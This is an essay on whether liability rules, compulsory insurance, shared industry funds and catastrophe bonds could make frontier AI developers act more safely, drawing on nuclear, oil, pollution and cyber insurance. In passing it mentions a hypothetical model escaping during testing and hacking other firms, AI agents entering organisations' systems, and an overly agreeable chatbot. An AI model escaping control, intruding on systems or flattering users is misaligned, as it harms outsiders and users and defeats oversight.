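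Tank owners bore very little of each loss. Minimum deductibles were $5,000 or $10,000, while the average clean-up cost $125,000. Their main incentive to replace a tank was a lower premium, and this incentive worked because insurers could easily find out each tank's age and material.

A premium also makes a company pay for risk while it still has money. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) conclude in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can give small firms the right incentives where fines after an accident fail, because those firms can avoid the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

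### The 5% rule for securitised loans

American finance has the closest equivalent to a compulsory first loss. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay them. Issuers of *asset-backed securities* bundle such loans and sell investors the right to the repayments. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required issuers to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and regulators limited their freedom to sell or hedge it. The rule took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans a year later.

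An issuer can keep the first losses on the whole bundle, an equal share of every slice, or a mixture of the two. The table compares the first two options for a $1 billion bundle, in millions of dollars. In the table, the first-loss slice covers exactly the first $50 million of losses, although the actual rule measures the slice by its market value.

| Loss on the loans | Issuer keeps the first loss | Issuer keeps 5% of every slice |
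|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 |

Both issuers comply with the same 5% rule, but when the loans lose $50 million, the issuer with the equal share loses $2.5 million and the other loses $50 million. If the total rises to $100 million, the issuer with the equal share loses another $2.5 million and the other issuer loses nothing more.

The rule's effect on home loans is hard to study because it exempts most of them. Loans that meet the regulators' definition of a safe mortgage are not covered, and a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled mortgage companies, satisfies the rule. In 2018 an appeals court also exempted managers who bundle corporate loans bought on the open market, because they had never owned the loans the rule required them to keep a share of.

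Commercial mortgages provide a better test. Craig Furfine (2020) found that after the rule took effect, lenders charged higher interest rates and lent less relative to a property's value and income. These terms should make default less likely, but they aren't evidence of how much investors eventually lost. The rule also lets outside investors hold the first-loss slice in place of the issuer, in which case lenders may be careful only because those investors refuse to buy bad loans.

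Evidence from before the crisis supports the same conclusion but has a different weakness. Begley and Purnanandam (2017) found that bundles of home loans with larger first-loss slices had fewer late payments than the loans' recorded features would predict. But issuers chose the size of the slice, and those who knew their loans were good may have made it larger to convince buyers. In that case, forcing every issuer to make the slice larger wouldn't improve the loans.

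Economists also disagree about how much damage selling loans did. Keys and colleagues (2010) compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Loans just above 620 were easier for lenders to sell, and they defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, even though the borrowers' scores were slightly better. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) replied that lenders used 620 as their own rule of thumb for how closely to check an applicant, so the difference didn't show that selling loans made lenders careless.

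### Pollution insurance in China

China began piloting pollution liability insurance in 2007, and in 2013 its government called for compulsory schemes in high-risk industries, such as those that handle heavy metals. Several studies have found that companies performed worse afterwards. One of them, *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Chen, Ding, Lou and Song, 2022), found that companies' environmental performance worsened after they bought the insurance.

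Companies that expect trouble have more reason to buy insurance, so some of them might have performed worse without it. Measures of environmental performance can also change because a company reports more, even if it pollutes no more than before. Other Chinese studies have found benefits from the insurance, including greater energy efficiency.

The Chinese finding is still what the moral-hazard model predicts if insurers take over a company's losses without checking how it behaves. It doesn't contradict the Michigan study, which shows that cover priced by risk is better than cover at a flat price. Owners in Michigan were covered both before and after the change in pricing, so the study doesn't compare insured owners with owners who had to pay for leaks themselves.

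### Cyber insurance

In cyber insurance, as in AI, the technology changes quickly and much of the danger is hidden in software. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They argue that insurers set premiums largely by a company's size and not by how well it protected its systems, so better security did little to lower its premium.

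Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, an insurer may provide a lawyer as well as money. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, accepts that these lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may protect the customer from lawsuits without helping it prevent the next attack.

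Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They used to rely on a long annual questionnaire, but now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from large cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some protections that customers must have, including software that looks for intruders on individual machines. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers set prices mostly by rough measures.

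These are reasons to think insurers could reduce attacks, but not evidence that attacks have fallen. Insurers can also profit by raising prices or adding exclusions. Trout's reply doesn't compare breaches at insured and uninsured companies the way Yin and colleagues compared leaks in Michigan and Illinois.

Trout thinks that governments can stop companies from suppressing findings by requiring them to disclose breaches and making them liable whether or not they were careless. A company that has to pay either way gains less by hiding its mistakes. Trout's example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American law began making employers pay for injuries at work, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But that fall began years after the laws changed, and machinery improved over the same period, so insurers can't be credited with all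 of it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Before the law changed, small Texas drillers could walk away from their wells, and Michigan's tank owners paid the same fee however badly they maintained their tanks. Both had so little reason to be careful that even a modest annual premium could change their behavior. Trout argues more generally that insurance is most likely to reduce harm where companies' incentives were already poor. Insurance is more likely to make a company less careful if the company had been paying for its own accidents, which may be what happened in China.

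The insurers in Texas and Michigan could also judge the risk from a few simple facts, such as a tank's age or a driller's finances. The remedies were well known, and leaks were common enough for insurers to see whether their prices were right. Cyber insurers had plenty of claims too, but a company's security is much harder to inspect than a tank, and hackers change their methods.

| Setting | Main similarity to frontier AI | Main difference |
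|---|---|---|
| Hazardous work in the 1970s | Claims may arrive after the responsible firm has gone | A dangerous process needs a plant, while anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Texas wells | A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes | The usual bill is small and predictable |
| Michigan tanks | The owner controls the precautions | Insurers know what makes a tank leak |
| Securitised loans | The seller knows more than outsiders and profits from selling quickly | Thousands of loans reveal bad lending within a few years |
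| Chinese pollution insurance | Insurance may replace a company's own exposure to loss | Regulators know which pollutants to measure |
| Cyber insurance | Risks change quickly, and one fault can affect many customers | Most policyholders use software and don't develop it |

For losses that developers can afford, the Texas results apply much better to small developers than to large ones. A start-up that releases a powerful open-weight model resembles a small driller, because it can close down and leave others with the damage. If it had to buy a bond, an insurer would have to decide whether its model was worth the risk, and some start-ups would probably leave the market. Anthropic, which has enough cash to pay a $20 billion judgment, looks more like the large Texas drillers, whose output and violations hardly changed.

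Like a small driller, even the richest AI developer couldn't pay for an extreme loss in full. But the Texas insurers sold thousands of separate bonds, mostly to firms whose failures would cost the insurers little. Only a few frontier developers would need a bond, and each bond would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars to change a developer's decisions about a $100 billion disaster.

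## Would paying for harm change what frontier developers do?

A frontier developer that can pay any damages a court awards has the financial motive to prevent harm that small Texas drillers lacked, but its executives may still treat lawsuits as a minor cost. Liability probably gives developers a reason to fix frequent harms whose victims sue. It does less to slow a race for market share, and an outside insurer would do more to slow that race only if it could stop a release.

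### Harm to people who aren't customers

A chatbot that invents facts loses customers to competitors, so its developer has reason to make it more accurate whether or not anyone sues. But if a model escapes during testing and breaks into other companies' computers, an example Trout gives, the victims aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere. Trout's review of economic research finds that liability matters more for harm to such outsiders than for harm to customers.

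Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same distinction in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that group's work. A developer and its business customers can divide responsibility by contract, but nobody can sign a contract with every stranger a model might injure.

Liability also suits a technology that nobody understands well. A regulator has to know which safeguards work before it can sensibly require one, but a developer that expects to pay for harm can use any precaution that prevents it. People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same liability rule, because a developer whose models turn out to be harmless pays nothing.

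Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes a company pay for its emissions but lets it decide how to cut them. Nobody can measure AI risk in advance, so a government can't tax it in the same way, and damages have to take the place of the tax. The comparison is weakest for rare disasters, because a developer might go decades without paying for one, whereas a power company pays a carbon price every year.

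### What developers have done after lawsuits

OpenAI's published rules for its models protect copyrighted text more firmly than they restrict medical advice, and copyright owners have won the largest payment from a developer so far. This is consistent with the theory that the prospect of paying for harm influences developers' rules. But the difference may also exist because copying is easier to define than bad medical advice, and because users lose little when a model refuses to recite a novel.

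In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, from its consumer app. IBTimes UK reports that critics had called the model overly agreeable. Families had been suing for months, so the withdrawal may have been a response to liability, but developers also retire old models for commercial reasons. In January, despite the suits, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated service for medical questions.

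The suit over Mathias Habib's death covers conversations before and after GPT-4o's withdrawal. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life on 30 March 2026, and that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities before he died on 22 April, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, months of litigation over earlier deaths had not led OpenAI to fix a similar failure.

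There is no record of how developers respond to paying for larger harms. None of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The organisations whose systems AI agents entered this year are not known to have received any payment, so if developers have tightened their tests since then, paying damages is unlikely to be the reason.

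### A race that makes delay expensive

The table uses the earlier example, in which a month's delay for testing costs a developer $200 million in profit and cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 5% to 3%. The first row assumes that the developer would pay for the whole disaster, and each later row changes one assumption. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting | Waits? |
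|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all harm and judges the risk correctly | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| Waiting adds a 1% chance of losing a market position worth $100 billion | 1,200 | 400 | No |
| The founder thinks waiting cuts the risk by only 0.2 percentage points | 200 | 40 | No |
| Managers ignore the three quarters of claims that will arrive after they leave | 200 | 100 | No |
| The developer is liable only for negligence and already meets the industry's standard | 200 | 0 | No |

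In the second row, a rival would gain most of what the developer would lose by falling behind, so society still gains from the delay. But the developer would wait only if it expected to pay more than $60 billion, three times the harm, for the $20 billion disaster.

The valuations investors give AI developers suggest that such stakes are realistic. By Trout's figures, investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. A start-up that is losing money also has more to fear from disappointed investors than from a lawsuit. In an economic model that Trout describes, a firm may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears that damages will bankrupt it. If it mainly fears bankruptcy from low profits, it takes even less care than would be expected from its limited assets.

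Trout argues that competition is crowding out safety. He cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These anecdotes and opinions don't show what developers would have done under less competition.

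Liability could slow the race if it applied to every competitor. A developer whose rivals also face a $20 billion bill has less reason to expect them to rush ahead. In the example, waiting becomes worthwhile again once the chance of losing the market position falls below 0.2%. But courts may be unable to hold some rivals liable. Weil, who wants AI governance to centre on liability, warns in *The limits of liability* (2024) that strict rules in one country could push development abroad, where victims may struggle to enforce a judgment.

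At least one developer also has less reason to fear running out of money. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and has since raised more than $90 billion. It can afford a month's delay far more easily than in 2025, though it could still lose its lead by waiting.

### Founders who trust themselves and managers who move on

Founders of technology companies tend to be more optimistic and overconfident than other people, and venture capitalists pay them to take risks. Trout adds that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This is a version of the winner's curse, which also affects insurers that bid too low.

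Even well-intentioned developers can release a dangerous model by mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one will is about 23%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because a single mistaken developer can release a model that all the others would have held back.

The people who run these companies acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic. Trout himself notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out". But a founder can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still trust his own company to handle it, and may even see the danger as a reason to build it before others do.

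Managers have a different reason to neglect rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before it happens, while the cost of preventing it appears in every quarter's results. Shareholders bear the damages through the price of their shares, but they can't lose more than they invested. A venture fund that expects most of its companies to fail may not worry much about the added risk that damages will bankrupt one of them.

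An annual premium would make the company pay some of the future cost while the manager is still in charge. Criminal liability would go further, because nobody can pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. Grande reports that the senators who called for civil and criminal liability in September argued that it would give developers more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents. But prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, and an optimistic founder may sincerely have thought the model was safe.

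### Research that also protects rivals

Even perfect liability would leave developers with too little reason to fund safety research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would reduce expected damages by $40 million at each of five developers. It would save the industry $200 million in damages, but no single developer would spend $100 million to save $40 million.

Weil concedes this point. Other developers can use a safety technique without reducing its value to the developer that found it, and keeping it secret is hard. He suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Trout would rather have one insurer cover all the leading developers, since it would gain the whole $200 million through lower claims. As a precedent, car insurers jointly fund an American institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

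The gap is smaller for research that also improves the product. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Exploratory work on controlling future systems doesn't improve the product, so developers are more likely to leave it to someone else.

Liability also leaves out the damage one developer's accident would do to the others. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong. If an AI disaster led the public to reject the technology, careful developers could lose billions, and they could hardly sue the careless one for the loss of public trust.

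### What negligence law rewards

Trout notes that courts largely judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A developer that already meets the usual standard therefore gains nothing in court from the extra month of testing. It may even end up worse off, because if the tests work well and others adopt them, courts could expect them from every developer in later cases.

An insurer that covered the whole industry would face the same temptation under a negligence rule. It would help the worst developer catch up with the others, but it might not fund research that raised the standard for all its customers. Strict liability removes that temptation, because the insurer would have to pay for accidents at careful companies too.

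Negligence liability still puts pressure on developers that lag behind the rest of the industry, and courts can decide that an entire industry has been careless. If legislators protected every developer that followed a checklist, negligence liability would put pressure only on those that didn't follow it. Weil and Arnold oppose such *safe harbours* because a developer would then have much less reason to take any precaution that the checklist left out.

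A New Jersey bill would replace negligence with strict liability for chatbots. The provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if it had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. An Assembly committee approved the bill in October, but neither house has passed it. The bill protects users, whom competition already protects to some extent, but the case for strict liability is strongest for outsiders. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

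### The $20 billion thought experiment

In his thought experiment, Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. The cash would ensure that each company could pay, so if the two men carried on as before, inability to pay can't have been the main reason for any lack of care.

The experiment is a harsh test because a reserve costs a developer the same however careful it is. If idle cash costs 8% a year in lost returns, holding $20 billion costs $1.6 billion a year. Only the prospect of losing the $20 billion gives the developer a reason to be careful, and executives who think an accident is very unlikely will give that prospect little weight.

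Anthropic's recent history comes close to a test of whether being able to pay for harm changes how cautious a developer is. In 2025 a $20 billion liability might have bankrupted the company, and it now has about $240 billion in cash. But its revenue, its models and the law have also changed since then, so it would be hard to tell whether the extra cash caused any change in its caution.

If Trout is right, forcing developers to keep the first loss won't be enough. A retention, a cash reserve or a captive leaves the decision with the same executives under the same pressures. An outside insurer gains nothing when its customer wins the race. It must also plan for rare disasters. European rules, for instance, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

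If such an insurer covered the whole $20 billion and charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion for a developer that released its model at once and $600 million for one that waited a month. Even a founder who thought the danger was imaginary would save $400 million by waiting, and a manager would see the saving in this year's accounts. The premium would therefore correct for the founder's optimism and the manager's focus on the short term.

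Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would leave competitive pressure unchanged. For a developer that might lose its market position, waiting to finish the tests would still cost $1,200 million and gain $400 million. To overcome that pressure, the insurer would have to refuse cover until the tests were finished. A refusal would stop the release only if the law required cover, as Trout proposes. If one insurer made the same demand of every leading developer, waiting would no longer let a rival take the lead.

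The nuclear industry offers mixed evidence on outside control. American plants already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Afterwards the operators created their own inspection body, which once got a plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. This worked largely because the regulator could revoke the company's licence.

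### Do insurers know enough to say no?

An insurer can use a veto well only if it can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can. Many AI incidents never become public. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the victim's insurer may learn that AI was involved. Few insurers employ people who could audit a frontier model, and brokers and customers press them to keep assessments light. Even experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

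Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to demand safeguards that help in court without making models safer, much as some cyber insurers have done. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they call instead for rules that make developers report harms and test their systems. They admit that regulators would face many of the same problems.

Trout replies that governments lack expertise too, because the developers have nearly all of it. An insurer owned by the developers could borrow their engineers. Trout also argues that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would slow an industry that is moving too fast, though they would slow careful and careless developers equally.

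A lack of information undermines an insurer's decision to approve or refuse a model more than it undermines the price it sets. An insurer that can't tell a useful model from a dangerous one must approve both or refuse both. It will be tempted to approve them if it competes with other insurers. But if it is the only one that can provide legally required cover, it may find refusal safer, and the public would then lose the useful model along with the dangerous one.

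### Useful products and hidden incidents

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited. This is less true of frontier developers, which already operate with far less cover than they might need. They could still withdraw a useful product if they had to pay for all of its harm but received only part of its benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $1 billion a year to its users, brings its developer $200 million in profit before damages, and causes $300 million in harm. Society gains $700 million a year, but a strictly liable developer would lose $100 million a year and shut the chatbot down unless it could raise the price.

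Weil and Arnold accept that excessive litigation is a danger in fields like healthcare, where people often suffer injuries even when everyone is careful. They worry about it least for extreme harms, which are rare and easy to recognise. This favours strict liability for catastrophes that injure outsiders and more caution about liability for ordinary advice to users, which is roughly the opposite of the New Jersey bill's approach.

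Heavier liability also gives developers more reason to hide what went wrong. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's builder, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle before more came out. Under strict liability, a developer gains less by hiding carelessness, but it can still gain by hiding that its model was involved.

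Several state laws require some openness from developers. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require developers to report major incidents, though it would override some of the state laws.

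Privacy rules, however, may make some claims harder to prove. The New Jersey bill would stop chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years, which would protect users' privacy but could destroy the evidence for a claim brought years after the harm.

The penalties for hiding an incident are also small. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's law limits fines to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If hiding an incident would save a developer $100 million in expected damages, a fine of that size won't deter it. The law's protection for whistleblowers may be a stronger deterrent, because an executive who wants to hide an incident needs every engineer who saw it to stay quiet.

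## Who could pay for losses above what developers and insurers can bear?

A developer with $20 billion in cash and $500 million of insurance could pay about a fifth of a $100 billion loss. Victims would bear the rest unless rival developers, investors or taxpayers had agreed in advance to pay it. The American nuclear industry has had such an arrangement since 1957, and several proposals for AI borrow from it. The proposals differ in how much money they could raise and in whether the developer that caused the harm would still pay first.

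### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act sets out who pays when a nuclear power plant injures people or damages property beyond its site. Congress passed it in 1957 and has extended it to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives the current figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

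The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers sell, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the coverage limit.

If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all large U.S. nuclear reactors share the excess equally, whichever reactor failed. They owe at most about $158 million per reactor, which can raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors taking part. If that isn't enough, they owe up to another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Together with the first $500 million, this brings the total above $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider whether the victims need more help.

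The table applies these rules to three accidents, in millions of dollars.

| Damage | Site's insurer pays | Charge per reactor | All reactors pay | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 47 | 4,500 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 166 | 15,763 | 3,737 |

The last row assumes that victims receive all of the extra 5%. Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) describes the 5% as a charge for administrative costs, so victims may not receive all of it.

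After the $5 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor pays a charge of $47 million for that reactor, less than 1% of the damage, while a company with ten reactors that were not involved pays $474 million. Under the Act, the company that caused the accident therefore bears almost none of the first loss, though it also loses the use of its reactor.

Victims of a large nuclear accident might wait years for their money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission caps what owners must pay at $24.7 million per reactor a year (NRC, 2023), and must adjust the cap for inflation at least every five years. The 95 reactors together would therefore provide about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full charge would take more than six years. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

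Insurance was enough to pay the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the other reactor owners didn't have to contribute. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million of the $140 million available, including legal costs.

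Courts disagree about when a nuclear company is liable. In three federal appeals circuits, a company that followed federal safety rules has a defence. In the Eighth Circuit, two sisters exposed to radioactive material can sue under Missouri's law even if the company complied. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in May, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). A similar law for AI would need to specify what makes a developer liable as well as where the money comes from.

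### American Nuclear Insurers and NEIL

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers and reinsurers, is the only seller of the $500 million policies. ANI also administers the shared charge. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, not an annual one, according to ANI's *Insurance*.

In the United States, a compulsory policy covers the public for nuclear accidents, and all other property and liability policies exclude them. Insurers are now writing similar exclusions for AI, but no compulsory policy covers the public for harm caused by AI.

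Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies that run the reactors, insures damage at the plant itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford the clean-up, so it began requiring property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. NEIL is the only company that provides it. ANI reinsures part of NEIL's risk.

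ANI and NEIL also affect how carefully owners run their plants. ANI sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants and shares its recommendations with the owners. NEIL requires its members to belong to the industry's own inspection body, which once got a plant owner's top executives removed. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that ANI can afford this work because it has no competitors to copy its research, and can make demands because its customers have to be insured.

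### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a government subsidy to nuclear power, as EBSCO notes. The Act's liability cap spares reactor owners the cost of the worst accidents, so they can sell electricity for less than it costs society.

The cap's value to reactor owners depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. A $100 billion accident would exceed the owners' maximum by about $84 billion. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the cap saves its owner an average of about $840,000 a year, nearly as much as the premium for the first $500 million of coverage. If the chance is 1 in a million, it saves about $84,000 a year.

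Trout and colleagues point out that the arrangement has earned the government a modest net revenue. That doesn't answer the critics, because an insurer that charges too little for flood coverage also makes money until the first flood.

A better defence of the cap is that bankruptcy would limit the owner's payments anyway. If a power company worth $10 billion caused a $15 billion accident, unlimited liability would give the victims at most $10 billion plus whatever insurance the company had bought. Under the Act they can receive the full $15 billion, because the other reactor owners contribute. The cap costs victims money only if the company at fault could have paid more than about $16 billion itself.

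### A nuclear-style law for AI

Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed similar rules for frontier developers in a 2024 paper. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophic loss. The law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid.

The developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and capped, and the developer would have to buy insurance. *Exclusive* means victims could sue only the developer, not the cloud company or the business that used the model. Insurers would then face claims against one policyholder instead of every company in the chain.

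Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, but he also thinks that raising it far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would make them scale back their activity rather than take more care. A fixed cap becomes more of a subsidy as developers grow richer. In 2024, $200 billion was well above what any AI start-up could pay. Anthropic now has about $249 billion in cash, so after a $300 billion disaster a $200 billion cap would save it $49 billion at the victims' expense.

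Private insurers also could not provide $200 billion. Trout later estimated that they could cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company, and today's developers struggle to buy even $500 million of coverage. The proposal also sets no minimum retention, the amount of a loss that a developer must bear itself, so a developer could insure its losses from the first dollar. Its care would then depend on how well the insurer monitored it.

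CSIS objects that such a law is much easier to apply to nuclear power than to AI. The country has about a hundred reactors, in known places and regulated by one agency, and an accident at one is a single local event. A flaw in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once, in different industries with different regulators.

The objection is strongest on what should trigger payment. Everyone would know which reactor had melted down. But if a criminal attacked hospitals with a model that one company trained, another modified and a third put online, lawyers could argue for years about whether the attacks were one event and whose model caused it. The objection is weaker on who should pay, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor owners, and they are just as easy to identify.

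The small number of developers also limits how much a charge on each of them could raise. If five developers each paid $158 million, they would raise $790 million, about a twentieth of the $15 billion that the same charge raises from 95 nuclear reactors. To match that total, each developer would have to pay $3 billion. That is about 1% of Anthropic's cash and 5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had available in 2025, but more than 300 times the annual revenue of a small developer such as Imbue.

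### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a version without a fixed charge. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's claims with money from the surviving insurers. Trout, Weil and colleagues also list shared residual liability among the possible ways to cover catastrophic AI losses.

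In Friedman's main version, the developer at fault has to pay all it can before its rivals owe anything, so it bears the largest possible first loss.

Suppose a developer with $60 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, and its four rivals must cover the remaining $140 billion. If each rival can raise $50 billion, they can pay equal shares of $35 billion, and the victims receive the full $200 billion. But a disaster on that scale would probably frighten investors away from every AI company. If each rival could then raise only $25 billion, the victims would receive $160 billion, which is still $100 billion more than the first developer could pay alone.

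Shared liability also gives rivals a reason to care about each other's safety. The earlier $50 million precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. A developer that would bear $20 billion of that loss declines the precaution, because it reduces the developer's expected losses by only $20 million. If four rivals would have to pay the other $80 billion, the precaution reduces their combined expected losses by $80 million. They could give the developer the missing $30 million and still be $50 million better off between them.

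Friedman hopes for agreements like this, along with shared safety tools, outside audits and a mutual that the developers set up themselves. He thinks genuine safety agreements are probably legal under antitrust law, but he wants Congress to exempt them to remove any doubt. But each developer would still prefer that the others pay, and none can easily see what happens inside a competitor's laboratory.

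The rival developers would share the cost according to how risky each of them is. Friedman suggests estimating this risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures measure the scale of a developer's activity rather than how careful it is, so a developer that doubled its testing would still owe the same share.

Friedman also has doubts about requiring the developer at fault to run out of money first. If it failed, its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The law could instead make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum, or let an official decide. That would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm. With a threshold of $20 billion, Anthropic could leave its competitors to pay $80 billion of a $100 billion bill while keeping about $229 billion. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which the developer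 would repay over time if it survived.

The proposal helps only if courts find the first developer liable. Even then, it can't raise more than the whole industry has. The first developer's $60 billion and its four rivals' $200 billion would together cover less than 2% of the losses from a $16 trillion pandemic.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and some already take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying *catastrophe bonds*. Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

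The developer would set up a separate company to issue the bonds. Investors would pay for them in advance, and the company would keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, the company would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. If no such disaster happened before the bonds expired, the investors would get their money back.

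Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds usually want several times the expected loss on top of it, and more for a new risk. With a multiple of four to six, the yearly cost is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the sum covered.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million of cover at an annual rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%. According to the article, the market for these bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made them compulsory.

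Bonds would cost a little more than the 6% to 10% that Trout expects insurers to charge for catastrophic cover. In return, the money is certain to exist, because investors have already handed it over. But $500 million of bonds would equal only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

The bonds might still influence developers through their price. Reti and Weil would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its safety practices. Suppose a developer has $100 million of cover, and investors want a coupon equal to the expected loss plus a premium of five times that loss. At an expected loss of 3% a year, the coupon is $18 million a year. If better safeguards reduce the expected loss to 2%, the coupon falls to $12 million. The developer saves $6 million a year by reducing the expected payout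 by $1 million, provided the index reflects the improvement.

Building that index is the hard part. Trout and colleagues argue that bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting, because someone still has to measure the risk before investors will take it on. Several of them work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, but their evidence from the cyber market supports the argument. Hidden risks are a problem in that market too, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of its cover.

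AI bonds would have another disadvantage for investors. A hurricane rarely moves the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares just as the bondholders lost their money. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but they would want the developer to cover the cost.

Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody buys the bonds at plausible prices, the danger may be greater than developers have assumed. A lack of buyers may equally mean that investors can't judge the danger and would rather buy something else.

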